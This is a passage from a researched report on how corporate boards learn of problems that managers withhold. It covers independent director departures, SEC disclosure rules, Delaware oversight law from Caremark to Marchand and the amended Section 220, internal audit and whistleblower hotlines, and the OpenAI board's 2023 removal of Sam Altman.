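| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors disliked | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

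The shares also did worse than those of companies that lost no independent director, by 0.26 to 0.40 percentage points a month after adjusting for the type of company. That adds up to about 3% to 5% over a year. Return on assets fell by about 0.7 points more than at similar companies. Routine departures predicted none of this. Investors seem to notice the difference, since share prices tend to fall when a surprise departure becomes public, according to the published version, *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*

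These differences are real, but a surprise departure is a poor predictor of trouble, because only about 22% of companies had any of the bad events after one.

### Whether directors leave because they know

Trouble may follow a surprise departure because the director saw it coming and left, or because the company lost a good director. Fahlenbrach and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 124 directors who died in office. A death removes a director suddenly, regardless of what she expected, so if losing a director caused the trouble, it should also follow deaths. They found no significant effect after deaths and concluded that directors leave because they expect problems.

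The test covers only 124 deaths, so it could miss a moderate effect. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also cite Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), who found that share prices fell on average after 108 sudden director deaths, mainly when the director was especially important to the board. Losing a director can therefore do some harm, even if directors' foresight explains most of the pattern.

Even a director who expects problems may not know what they are. Suppose she asks twice for the safety record of a new product and gets a vague answer each time. She resigns, and a year later the company recalls the product. Her resignation would count as a successful prediction, but she left because management had not told her enough. Another director might leave because he had read the safety record. The two resignations would look the same in the data, although only the second director was well informed. A director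 may also leave because she expects a hard year with many extra meetings.

Directors have good reason to leave early. Research that Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite shows that outside directors lose other board seats after a fraud lawsuit or a restatement. In a 2009 survey by *Corporate Board Member* and PricewaterhouseCoopers, 26% of directors who had resigned or planned to resign gave concerns about their liability and reputation as the reason. In *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, Stulz (2010) presented such departures as a neglected drawback of independent boards. An executive whose career depends on the company has to stay and deal with the problem, but an independent director can resign, and without what she knows or suspects, the remaining directors have even less information.

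### What the company has to disclose

US companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. Before August 2004, a director's departure appeared there only if she left over a disagreement and asked the company to disclose it. Companies must now report departures whatever the reason. If a director resigns because she disagrees with the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company must describe the disagreement. It must also file any letter she wrote about it and give her a chance to respond to its description.

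Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that in about half of the director departures they could check, the company either did not file the required report or announced the departure only in the papers for its annual meeting.

Open disputes are rare, and researchers have found many of them at small companies. Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen (2011) studied 181 directors who resigned amid disputes at 80 small firms. That is more than two directors per firm, so directors in a dispute often seem to leave together. Marshall (2010) collected 278 resignations after boardroom disputes. Shareholders can learn from such resignations what the argument was about, but directors who are willing to speak may differ from the many who leave quietly.

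The reasons directors give for leaving are also unreliable. According to Fahlenbrach and colleagues, Bar-Hava and colleagues (2013) found that directors generally did not give their true reasons. A director who says she needs more time for other work may be telling the truth, or she may be avoiding a fight. Fahlenbrach and colleagues therefore used a statistical model, rather than the stated reasons, to infer which departures were surprises.

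Companies have reported disagreements just as rarely in more recent filings. Eckstein and Granov, in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (2024), read more than 54,000 Form 8-K reports that S&P 500 companies had filed since 2016. Of 3,825 resignations, companies attributed only four to a disagreement, or about one in 1,000. Even these disclosures usually came after the conflict was already public, so shareholders learned little from them. The sample included only companies that were in the index at the time of the study, which leaves out many that had failed or shrunk, and disputes may have been more common at those companies.

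Some of the other resignations probably involved disagreements too. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company reported no disagreement. News reports later described his objections to its spending on the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds. Press accounts of boardroom events are not proof, but they show that a formal filing may reveal little.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which was not in the S&P 500, is a recent exception. All seven of its independent directors resigned together in September 2024 because they disagreed with the chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, about the company's direction. That left her as the only director, according to Intelligize's *Mass Resignation of 23andMe Directors Caps Year Beset by Board Drama*. Investors already knew the company was in trouble because it had lost $667 million in its last financial year. The resignations revealed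 that the board and Wojcicki could not agree on a remedy, but gave no sign that she had hidden anything from the directors.

Eckstein and Granov suggest several reasons why directors usually stay silent. Directors who protest may get a reputation as troublemakers and lose the chance to join other boards. They may not want to embarrass colleagues who have become friends, or may have pay at stake. They may also fear a lawsuit, because two Delaware decisions in 2013, involving the Chinese companies Puda Coal and Fuqi, suggested that directors could breach their duties by resigning when they should have stayed to protect shareholders.

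## What Delaware law lets directors rely on and requires them to ask

Directors sometimes learn that managers had known about a danger for years. Whether shareholders can then hold the directors responsible depends mostly on Delaware law. Shapira's *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) notes that more than 60% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware and that other states tend to follow its lead. The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties wherever it does business, so Delaware judges have ruled on cases involving companies that make ice cream in Texas and cars in Detroit. The Court of Chancery hears these cases without a jury, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals.

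Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute lets directors rely on what managers and experts tell them. Their oversight duty requires them to make sure that bad news can reach them, and to respond when it does.

### Relying on managers and experts

Under Section 141(e), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on an outsider, such as a banker, but the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* adds two conditions. The director must reasonably believe the matter is within the outsider's expertise, and someone acting for the company must have chosen the outsider with reasonable care. Read literally, the statute makes it easier for a director to rely on the finance chief than on an independent accountant, although the finance chief is more likely to have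 a stake in the answer.

By 2010, Delaware had protected directors who rely on information from management for more than 60 years (Uebler, 2010). A board that had to verify every figure would need a staff almost as large as management's. But the reliance must be both reasonable and in good faith, according to *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, part of an open law casebook on H2O.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, lost this protection. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had agreed to sell the company for $55 a share. He explained the deal to the board in a 20-minute talk, without having read the merger agreement. The directors approved the deal after a two-hour meeting, with no written summary and no valuation of the company. Nobody asked how Van Gorkom had arrived at $55, a price he himself had suggested to the buyer. The finance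 chief told them that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, but they did not ask what the range was.

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to two, that the directors had been grossly negligent. It held that Section 141(e) allows "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that a few questions would have shown the directors how little work had gone into setting the price. Many lawyers thought the ruling harsh, because $55 was about 45% more than the shares had been trading for. In 1986 the Delaware legislature let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies did so. Since then, shareholders seeking damages have generally had to show that directors were disloyal or acted in bad faith.

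The court set out the limits of relying on an expert in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000). Disney had given its president, Michael Ovitz, a contract that paid him about $140 million when he left after 14 months. The shareholders complained that the board's pay consultant had never worked out what an early departure would cost. The court held that they could overcome the directors' defence only by showing one of the following:

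- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert;
- they did not rely on the expert in good faith;
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence;
- they were to blame for a careless choice of expert;
- they overlooked an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said;
- the decision was so bad that it amounted to waste or fraud.

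The shareholders' complaint met none of these conditions, and Disney's directors won at trial after the shareholders revised it. The fifth condition is the most useful against a selective report, but it covers only obvious omissions. A director should notice if a factory proposal has no cost estimate, but she has no reason to notice that an engineer's memo is missing.

The protection may also be narrower than the words "fully protected" suggest. Skadden (2014), a law firm, warned that after the *Rural Metro* ruling a conscientious director might avoid damages but still suffer harm to her reputation. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that directors who rely on AI to monitor compliance need not understand its inner workings but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it.

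### From no duty to look to a duty to be told

Section 141(e) protects a director who relies on a report but does not settle whether she has to ask for one. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), employees of an electrical equipment maker had secretly fixed prices with competitors. The company had more than 30,000 employees, and its directors left pricing to managers. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had to act once they had cause for suspicion, but until then had no duty to set up a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing.

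Chancellor William Allen read that duty more broadly in *Caremark* (1996), when he reviewed a settlement between the shareholders and directors of Caremark, a health-care company. The company had paid about $250 million after being accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about whether the company obeys the law. He approved the settlement, which required little of the directors, and called a claim that directors had breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win.

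The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after the bank AmSouth paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. It held that directors breach their oversight duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously ignore its reports. Either way, they must know that they are not doing their job. Because this counts as disloyalty, the exemption for carelessness does not protect them. AmSouth's directors had set up a reporting system and no red flag had reached them, so the court dismissed the case.

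Bad faith is hard to prove, and procedure makes it harder. The company paid the fine, so any claim against the directors belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf usually have to show that most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They must show this with specific facts, before they can use the lawsuit to question witnesses. Courts therefore dismissed most oversight claims at the start.

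### Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries, of Brenham, Texas, made only ice cream. Between 2009 and 2013, inspectors found several food safety problems at its plants. According to StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary for law students, the company had five positive tests in 2013 for listeria, a bacterium that can kill people with weak immune systems. An outside laboratory reported another positive result in January 2014, and the company had ten positive tests over that year. In early 2015, one product contained more coliform bacteria, a sign of poor hygiene, than the law allowed.

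Managers received the ten listeria reports, but the minutes of board meetings in the year before the outbreak never mentioned them, as VanHofwegen notes in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell recalled some products in February 2015, and the directors first discussed listeria two days later. They left the response to managers, and the company did not recall all its products until April.

Three people died. Federal inspectors found major deficiencies at all three plants, including condensation the company had failed to prevent and buildings in such poor repair that they could contaminate food. Blue Bell shut the plants and laid off more than a third of its employees, according to StudyBuddy Pro. It ran so short of cash that it had to accept a private-equity investment that greatly reduced existing shareholders' stakes.

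One of those shareholders, Jack Marchand, obtained the board's minutes and sued. The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The manuals and audits showed that managers had tried to comply with the law, but not that the directors had tried to find out whether the managers succeeded.

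The Supreme Court found no sign in the record of a board-level system for overseeing food safety. No committee was responsible for it, and the board had no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had given the directors some favourable information about safety but left out the reports that contradicted it. Because Blue Bell sold only food, the court regarded safety as "mission critical". Judges can infer bad faith if shareholders can plausibly claim that a board made "no efforts to make sure it is informed" of such an issue (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

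Marchand also sued two executives, including the chief executive, Paul Kruse, so he had to show that most of the 15 directors could not judge Kruse impartially. The lower court thought that seven could not, one short of a majority. The Supreme Court decided that an eighth, W.J. Rankin, was not independent of the Kruse family. Rankin was a former finance chief who had spent 28 years at Blue Bell. According to StudyBuddy Pro, he started as administrative assistant to Kruse's father, who helped him rise.

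As in the Boeing case, the court had to assume that the shareholder's allegations were true. The directors may have heard more about safety than their minutes recorded. But managers knew about the positive tests for two years, and no record shows that they told the board.

### Which risks and which warnings count

Directors need a board-level system only for the most important risks. Shapira finds that courts treat a risk as mission critical if its importance is obvious or the company says it is important, and he suggests adding risks that could ruin the company's reputation. Aircraft safety was obviously important at Boeing. The judge in the McDonald's case treated sexual harassment as mission critical because the company had described itself as "America's best first job" and stressed respectful workplaces in its code of conduct.

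The system need not work well. Hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, whose full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim because the board had given the subject to a committee, which met and heard a briefing on it. The judge thought the committee's failure to tell the other directors more was poor oversight, not bad faith. Shapira contrasts SolarWinds with Boeing, whose board minutes mentioned safety several times, though mostly in connection with the regulator. He concludes that courts are trying to distinguish sincere efforts at oversight from those made for show.

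A warning counts as a red flag only if it is specific and clearly connected to the later harm. Reports of trouble in the housing market did not put Citigroup's directors on notice of wrongdoing inside the bank. An agreement that UPS signed with a regulator in 2005 was not a red flag for new violations five years later, because the company appeared to have solved the problem. A judge held that J.C. Penney's $50 million settlement of a lawsuit over its advertised prices was not a red flag because the company had admitted nothing. Walmart and the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, however, received so many warnings about their opioid sales that judges inferred the directors must have known.

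Directors who know about a violation cannot allow it on the grounds that the profit would exceed the fine. Delaware judges treat a plan to profit by breaking the law as disloyal.

### Officers must report upward

For most of this history, courts applied the oversight duty to directors, who can rarely learn anything that an executive does not pass on. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers have the duty too. McDonald's shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored widespread sexual harassment and committed some himself. Laster ruled that an officer must make a good-faith effort to gather information about his own area and must report red flags to the chief executive or the board. A human resources chief must watch for harassment, but might also have to report clear signs of fraud that he came across.

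About five weeks later, Laster dismissed the claim against the McDonald's directors because they had responded once they learned of the problem. They might have fared worse if they had never heard of it.

The ruling on officers could greatly affect what boards hear, because it gives a manager a legal reason to report bad news he would rather keep to himself. But the board usually decides whether the company sues an officer, and a manager who honestly misjudges a problem has not acted in bad faith. Engineers at General Motors who thought stalling was not a safety issue would probably have satisfied Laster's test.

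### Whether the law rewards not knowing

Suppose a director of an ice-cream company is deciding whether to ask for every positive listeria test. If she asks and learns of ten, she must press for an expensive clean-up, and shareholders may sue her if she does nothing. If she never asks, she can't have ignored a red flag. A duty that applies only to directors who know of a problem therefore gives her a reason not to find out. Shapira adds that directors paid in shares gain from high profits and can avoid blame more easily if they don't know how the company earned them.

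The effect of *Marchand* depends on what the directors receive:

| What the board receives on food safety | Legal risk before 2019 | Legal risk since *Marchand* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it has no system for getting reports | Low in practice, because courts usually dismissed such claims | High, because judges may infer bad faith |
| Regular summaries in which managers leave out the bad tests | Low | Fairly low, unless directors accept them uncritically |
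| The bad tests, and it does nothing | High | High |
| The bad tests, and it makes a serious attempt to fix the problem | Low | Low |

*Marchand* changes the first row most. A director of a food company can no longer count on avoiding liability if she hears nothing from management. She is safest if she gets the bad news and acts on it, but getting regular summaries that omit it is nearly as safe and takes much less effort.

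A board whose managers choose what it hears still has a reporting system and, under Section 141(e), may rely on it in good faith. GM's directors won their case even though the quality reports they received did not mention the ignition switch. In 2017 the Court of Chancery rejected the idea that directors must monitor the monitors. Zurn's Boeing ruling was tougher on directors who accept whatever managers tell them, but the directors settled, so the Supreme Court never reviewed it. The law therefore does more about boards that receive no reports than about boards whose managers filter them, though filtering is probably the more common problem.

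Directors never had a very strong legal incentive to stay ignorant, because they almost never pay damages themselves. Shapira cites research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies paid out of their own pockets. The risk of losing other board seats after a scandal gives a director a stronger reason to ask about listeria than the risk of legal liability does.

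### Board minutes as evidence

Shareholders need specific facts before they sue, and Section 220 of the corporation statute helps by letting them inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. To investigate wrongdoing, a shareholder must show a credible basis for suspecting it, which is easier than proving it.

Minutes can help a shareholder even if they contain nothing incriminating, because a judge can infer from a gap in them that the board neglected a subject, as Zurn did in the Boeing case. A judge can draw the same inference when a company hides too much. Walmart blacked out large parts of the documents it gave shareholders, and the judge took the missing passages as a sign that directors might not have dealt with the problem.

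During the 2010s, courts became more willing to order companies to produce emails as well. Boeing produced 630,000 pages. Emails show what people thought at the time, whereas lawyers can polish minutes after a meeting. Morris James (2026) explains, in its account of a case under the old law, that orders to produce emails were still the exception.

The legislature narrowed this right on 25 March 2025. The amended statute lists nine categories of records, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records*, including the minutes of board and committee meetings, materials provided to the board, annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) notes that ordinary emails are not on the list. If a company has no minutes,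 a court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent". Otherwise, a shareholder who wants unlisted records must show a compelling need and prove that those records are essential.

The amendment should do little harm to a claim like Marchand's, which rested on what the minutes left out. But it makes it much harder for shareholders to discover that managers withheld something from the board. For example, the Wells Fargo risk committee received a presentation that put dismissals at 230. Under the new list, a shareholder could obtain that presentation, but probably not the earlier draft with the 1% figure or the emails about removing it. Directors also have more reason to care how their minutes read, since the minutes may be nearly all that outsiders see.

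Courts have applied the amended Section 220 only a few times. In *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project*, decided on 8 December 2025, a magistrate determined which records a shareholder could obtain to value the company (Delaware Litigation, *Chancery Interprets New Section 220*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) identifies *Moran v. Unation* as the first decision, but it came two weeks after *Trematerra*. *Moran* is also a weak test of the statute because Unation never appeared in court.

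The Delaware Supreme Court has since made it somewhat easier to show a credible basis. In a case about the media company Paramount, decided in March 2026, it allowed judges, in some circumstances, to consider evidence that emerges after a shareholder has made her demand. The vote was three to two, according to Barnard's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions*. The court also addressed news reports based on confidential sources, as McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* explains. The dissenting judges feared that shareholders would file before looking for evidence.

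Soon afterwards, a magistrate ordered a company to produce informal board materials because a *New York Times* article contradicted its minutes, according to Skadden's *Hindsight is 2020* (2026). In August 2026, another magistrate found grounds to investigate how the board of Dayforce, a software company, had approved the company's sale, although Dayforce had already handed over 54 documents, including formal board materials. Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes* treats the case as a lesson in keeping minutes. Tidy minutes therefore do not always end an inquiry, but magistrates made most of these decisions, and higher judges may disagree.

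### How often claims succeed

Surviving a motion to dismiss is the main test for an oversight claim, because a company that fails to get one dismissed usually settles. Claims rarely survived before 2019. Skadden's *Delaware Courts Examine Caremark After Marchand and Clovis* (2020) calls Marchand and Clovis the first to survive in more than two decades, but claims against the directors of China Agritech and Fuqi, two companies operating in China, survived in 2013.

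Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw* reports that courts refused to dismiss claims in four of nine opinions in the three years after *Marchand*. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and many involved deaths or other extreme facts. Courts then seem to have become less receptive to these claims. Fried Frank, another law firm, notes that in later cases the court emphasised how hard the standard is to meet. In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concluded that courts rarely impose liability.

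Recent rulings mostly fit that conclusion. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a new shareholder suit against Boeing's directors and officers, filed after a door plug came off an aircraft in 2024. Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* takes the dismissal as proof that good records of oversight are a powerful defence. Earlier that year, a judge rejected an oversight claim over an investment that went bad because of others' alleged wrongdoing, according to a law firm's memo on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026).

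Former directors may face a greater risk of oversight claims if their company goes bankrupt, because the bankruptcy trustee takes over the company's files, including emails, and does not need to request them under Section 220. A trustee brought the oversight claim in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog also covers.

Oversight suits affect boards more than shareholders' record at trial suggests. When Shapira wrote, no claim that survived dismissal after *Marchand* had ended in a trial verdict for shareholders. But by 2023, five of the ten largest settlements ever in suits on a company's behalf were in oversight cases, and no oversight case had been on that list before 2019. Insurers usually pay these settlements, and Aneiros and Woody (2023) expect the change to affect the market for directors' insurance.

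### Too weak or too strict

Shiman thinks the duty has little force in practice. The SolarWinds case supports him, since the board won even though it had gone two years without discussing the company's most important risk. A director who wants only to avoid liability can set up a committee, have it meet a few times a year and make sure the minutes mention the subject.

Other critics worry that hindsight leads judges to ask too much of directors. A judge who has read about two plane crashes may find it hard to believe that a board could reasonably have spent its time on something else. Shapira, who supports the stricter approach overall, considers this its biggest drawback. He also objects to how courts have used improvements made after a disaster. Boeing's board set up a safety committee after the second crash, and the court treated this as a sign that the board had lacked proper oversight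 before. When Walmart agreed to tighten its controls on opioids, shareholders used the agreement against its directors in the same way. A board that expects its reforms to be used against it may prefer to pay a larger settlement and change less.

Both sides could be right, because courts may rarely hold directors liable while companies that fear a lawsuit still fill board packs with reports that exist mainly to be on file. Shapira argues that the paperwork is useful anyway, because a compliance officer who has to write a report for the board is more likely to uncover a problem early. Lawyers have paid more attention to oversight duties since *Marchand*. Shapira counted five law-firm memos on the subject on a leading governance website in the ten years before the decision and 35 in the next four. But a change in legal advice does not show that directors learned more. A better test would compare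 how many safety warnings reached boards before and after 2019, but companies rarely release the papers needed to do this.

Shapira also predicted that successful claims would stop increasing. The cases decided after *Marchand* concerned what boards had done in the early 2010s, and directors who have since changed their habits should be harder to sue. The recent dismissals are consistent with his prediction, but they would look much the same if boards had only learned to keep better minutes.

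## Ways for directors to learn what management does not tell them

Delaware law lets directors rely on what managers send them, but they can also question auditors without managers present, read staff complaints, visit factories and hire their own experts. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive withholds information because the board is ready to overrule him. He does not withhold more just because directors get better at finding things out for themselves, contrary to the usual objection that executives who feel watched will tell the board less. He is most likely to tell them less when he takes their questions as a sign that they are turning against him.

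### Internal auditors

Internal auditors can examine records and interview staff all year, which no director has time to do. *Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), from the foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, surveyed about 370 heads of internal audit in North America. Listed non-financial companies with more than 50,000 employees had the equivalent of 82 full-time auditors on average.

At 95% of listed companies, the head of internal audit formally reports to the audit committee or board, which oversees the audit plan and the audit head's pay. Most audit heads report to the finance chief on day-to-day matters such as expenses and staffing. In 2025, 26% of listed companies cut their internal audit staff, about twice as many as the year before.

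Directors' ability to learn from auditors also depends on which areas the auditors examine. Listed companies planned to devote 34% of their audit work to financial reporting, 12% to operations and 4% to fraud. Auditors who divide their work this way are much more likely to find a weak accounting control than a product defect such as a faulty ignition switch.

Managers sometimes interfere more directly. According to the Journal of Accountancy, 49% of 494 North American heads of internal audit had at some time been ordered to stay out of a high-risk area. *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, reports that nearly 55% had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding. These figures include auditors who received only one such order in their careers, and they don't show how many obeyed.

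Having internal auditors report directly to the audit committee may make them less willing to give directors bad news. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors rated the risk of fraud lower when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management, because they saw more personal danger in giving the committee bad news. A committee may demand to know who allowed a weakness that a finance chief could have fixed quietly, and the auditor then has to keep working with the people he has embarrassed.

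Internal auditors' skill may matter more than their reporting lines. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct*, studied 617 companies from 2000 to 2009. In an average year, executives at 9.9% of them were credibly accused of deliberate wrongdoing. The rate was about 2.3 percentage points lower where the quality of internal audit was one standard deviation above average. The auditors' competence accounted for this, and their objectivity made no measurable difference. Honest executives may also be more willing to pay for good auditors, so the auditors did not necessarily prevent the wrongdoing. But companies caught in misconduct later hired more experienced and better-qualified auditors, which suggests they thought skill had been lacking.

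### Private sessions

The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to meet periodically with the internal auditors and the external auditors, each without management in the room. Directors who are not executives must also meet regularly on their own. These sessions take perhaps half an hour of a meeting.

The auditors still decide what to mention. A committee chair who asks "Is there anything we should know?" makes it easy for them to say no. She will probably learn more by asking whether anyone told them to drop a finding, which work they postponed, and which executive took longest to hand over documents. Even then, the auditors may not know about a problem. An audit committee chair quoted in Tapestry Networks' *Combating corporate reporting fraud* (2024) said that a very complex fraud would be tricky for auditors or directors to spot "without inside intelligence".

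When directors hold a private session after every meeting, executives cannot infer from it what the directors suspect, so they have little reason to become more guarded. If the first private session is called in the middle of a dispute, it looks like an accusation. Routine sessions also protect the auditor, since nobody can tell from the calendar whether he asked to speak. The effects of these sessions are hard to measure because companies rarely keep detailed minutes of them.

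### Staff hotlines

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit committees to set up a way for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 companies that have reported since 2008 that a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline was a serious weakness in their controls.

Employees uncover a lot of fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from around the world. Tips revealed almost three times as many of these frauds as internal audit, the next most common method, and 55% of the tips came from employees, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. ACFE members investigated these cases, so the sample excludes frauds that nobody noticed. Boards most need tips about their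 own executives, because ACFE found that the median loss from frauds by owners and executives was more than nine times that from frauds by other employees.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They summarised an earlier version, covering about 900 companies, in a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*. A company that used its system one standard deviation more than average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. This suggests that more reports do not simply mean more wrongdoing, which would be expected to lead to more lawsuits.

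The same study found less use of hotlines at companies whose managers were harder to remove, and at companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings management. Hotlines may deter manipulation, or managers who manipulate the accounts may not advertise the hotline, in which case hotlines are least effective at the companies where the board most needs them.

Most hotline reports go to management, which helps explain why executives tolerate hotlines and why directors may learn little from them. The head of internal audit runs the ethics or whistleblower programme at 24% of listed companies in the IIA survey. Directors can ask for complaints about senior executives to go straight to the audit committee chair, and for a count of the rest by subject and location. A factory with no complaints in two years may be well run, or its workers may be afraid to complain.

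### Site visits and outside advisers

A site visit takes a day or two and shows a director things that nobody would put in a board pack, such as a half-empty warehouse. For years, General Electric expected each outside director to visit two of its businesses a year without corporate executives. Local managers still knew the date, but they have less control over what a director sees if the director visits the same plant twice or eats in the canteen.

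Managers may object that a director who talks to their staff undermines them. This objection is reasonable if she gives the staff instructions or repeats what an engineer told her and names the engineer. She can avoid undermining managers by giving no instructions, telling the chief executive where she is going, and not naming her sources. The closest test of the objection is Bennett's study of new airline routes, in which companies lost value once directors could travel to headquarters more easily, but the study did not examine talks with staff.

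An outside adviser has more time than a director and may know more about the subject. Since 2002, US audit committees have been able to hire their own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. But an adviser usually needs management's records, and one who hopes for more work from the company may soften the findings. A full investigation, like the one at Wells Fargo, costs too much to commission every year.

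When managers obstruct an outside adviser, the obstruction itself can alert directors to a problem. In October 2019, the supervisory board of Wirecard, a German payments company, asked the accounting firm KPMG to examine press allegations of fraud. KPMG reported the following April that it had not received enough evidence to confirm revenue that Wirecard attributed to outside partners. This did not prove fraud, but the missing documents gave the board a reason for suspicion that years of management reports had not. In June, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

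### More than one inside director

A second executive on the board can contradict the chief executive from first-hand knowledge. *Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) studied S&P 1500 companies whose chief executive was the only insider on the board. Posner (2017) gives the main figures, which cover 2003 to 2014. These chief executives earned about 81% more than their peers, or $4.6 million a year, after allowing for factors such as company size and performance. Profits were about 10% lower, and financial misconduct was 27% more likely. If four in 100 companies with more insiders had misconduct, about five in 100 with only one would.

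Pressure from securities analysts and large investors reduced the excess pay and the loss of profit but not the misconduct. This is consistent with analysts and investors monitoring a company's performance rather than its controls.

Zorn and colleagues used a statistical method meant to separate cause from effect, but the cause is still uncertain, because a chief executive powerful enough to raise his own pay may also be powerful enough to keep colleagues off the board. The mechanism is uncertain too. Posner reports the argument that an executive who only presents to the board won't challenge a boss who can easily fire him, but an inside director may be just as careful, because a board seat does not protect his executive job.

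An executive on the board may speak more freely if he could find a job elsewhere. Masulis and Mobbs (2008), in *Are All Inside Directors the Same*, looked at executives who sat on their own company's board and also on another company's. Replacing an ordinary inside director with one of these executives was associated with a return on operations 1.38 percentage points higher, or 2.25 points higher where knowledge of the particular company mattered most. Share prices rose when an inside director gained a seat on another company's board and fell when an inside director with such a seat left.

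These executives may simply be better managers, because Masulis and Mobbs found that their companies were already doing better before another board recruited them. Also, only about 7% of the 1,500 largest companies had one in 2003. Still, if a board wants a second insider, the best candidate is an executive director whom other companies would gladly hire. If the chief executive objects to such a colleague, the outside directors have reason to ask why.

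### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

When the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, its information came mainly from an inside director and another senior executive. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors. Three of the six directors were insiders: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

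Helen Toner, a former outside director of OpenAI, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that chief executive Sam Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about safety processes. In October 2023, two executives described their experiences with Altman to directors and supplied screenshots. Toner said the directors kept their plan to remove him secret because they expected him to undermine them if he found out.

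Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo and sent it only to the outside directors. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was.

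Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's account. OpenAI described his ownership of the fund as a temporary arrangement from which he did not profit. ChatGPT was a new way of using a type of model that OpenAI had been selling for months, and staff presented it as a research preview, so managers may not have thought the release needed the board's attention. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, wrote that they found Altman highly forthcoming.

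The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the old directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the summary does not settle whether Altman had misled the directors.

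The directors received information that Altman would not have given them, but keeping their sources secret stopped them from testing it. They could not ask him about the memo without revealing it, nor could they show employees why they had acted. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Sutskever changed sides, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute more strongly suggests that directors need someone who can check an accusation quickly before they act on it than that contact with executives below the chief executive destroys trust. It is weak evidence for the latter because that contact began only after trust was already poor.

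### Committees without insiders

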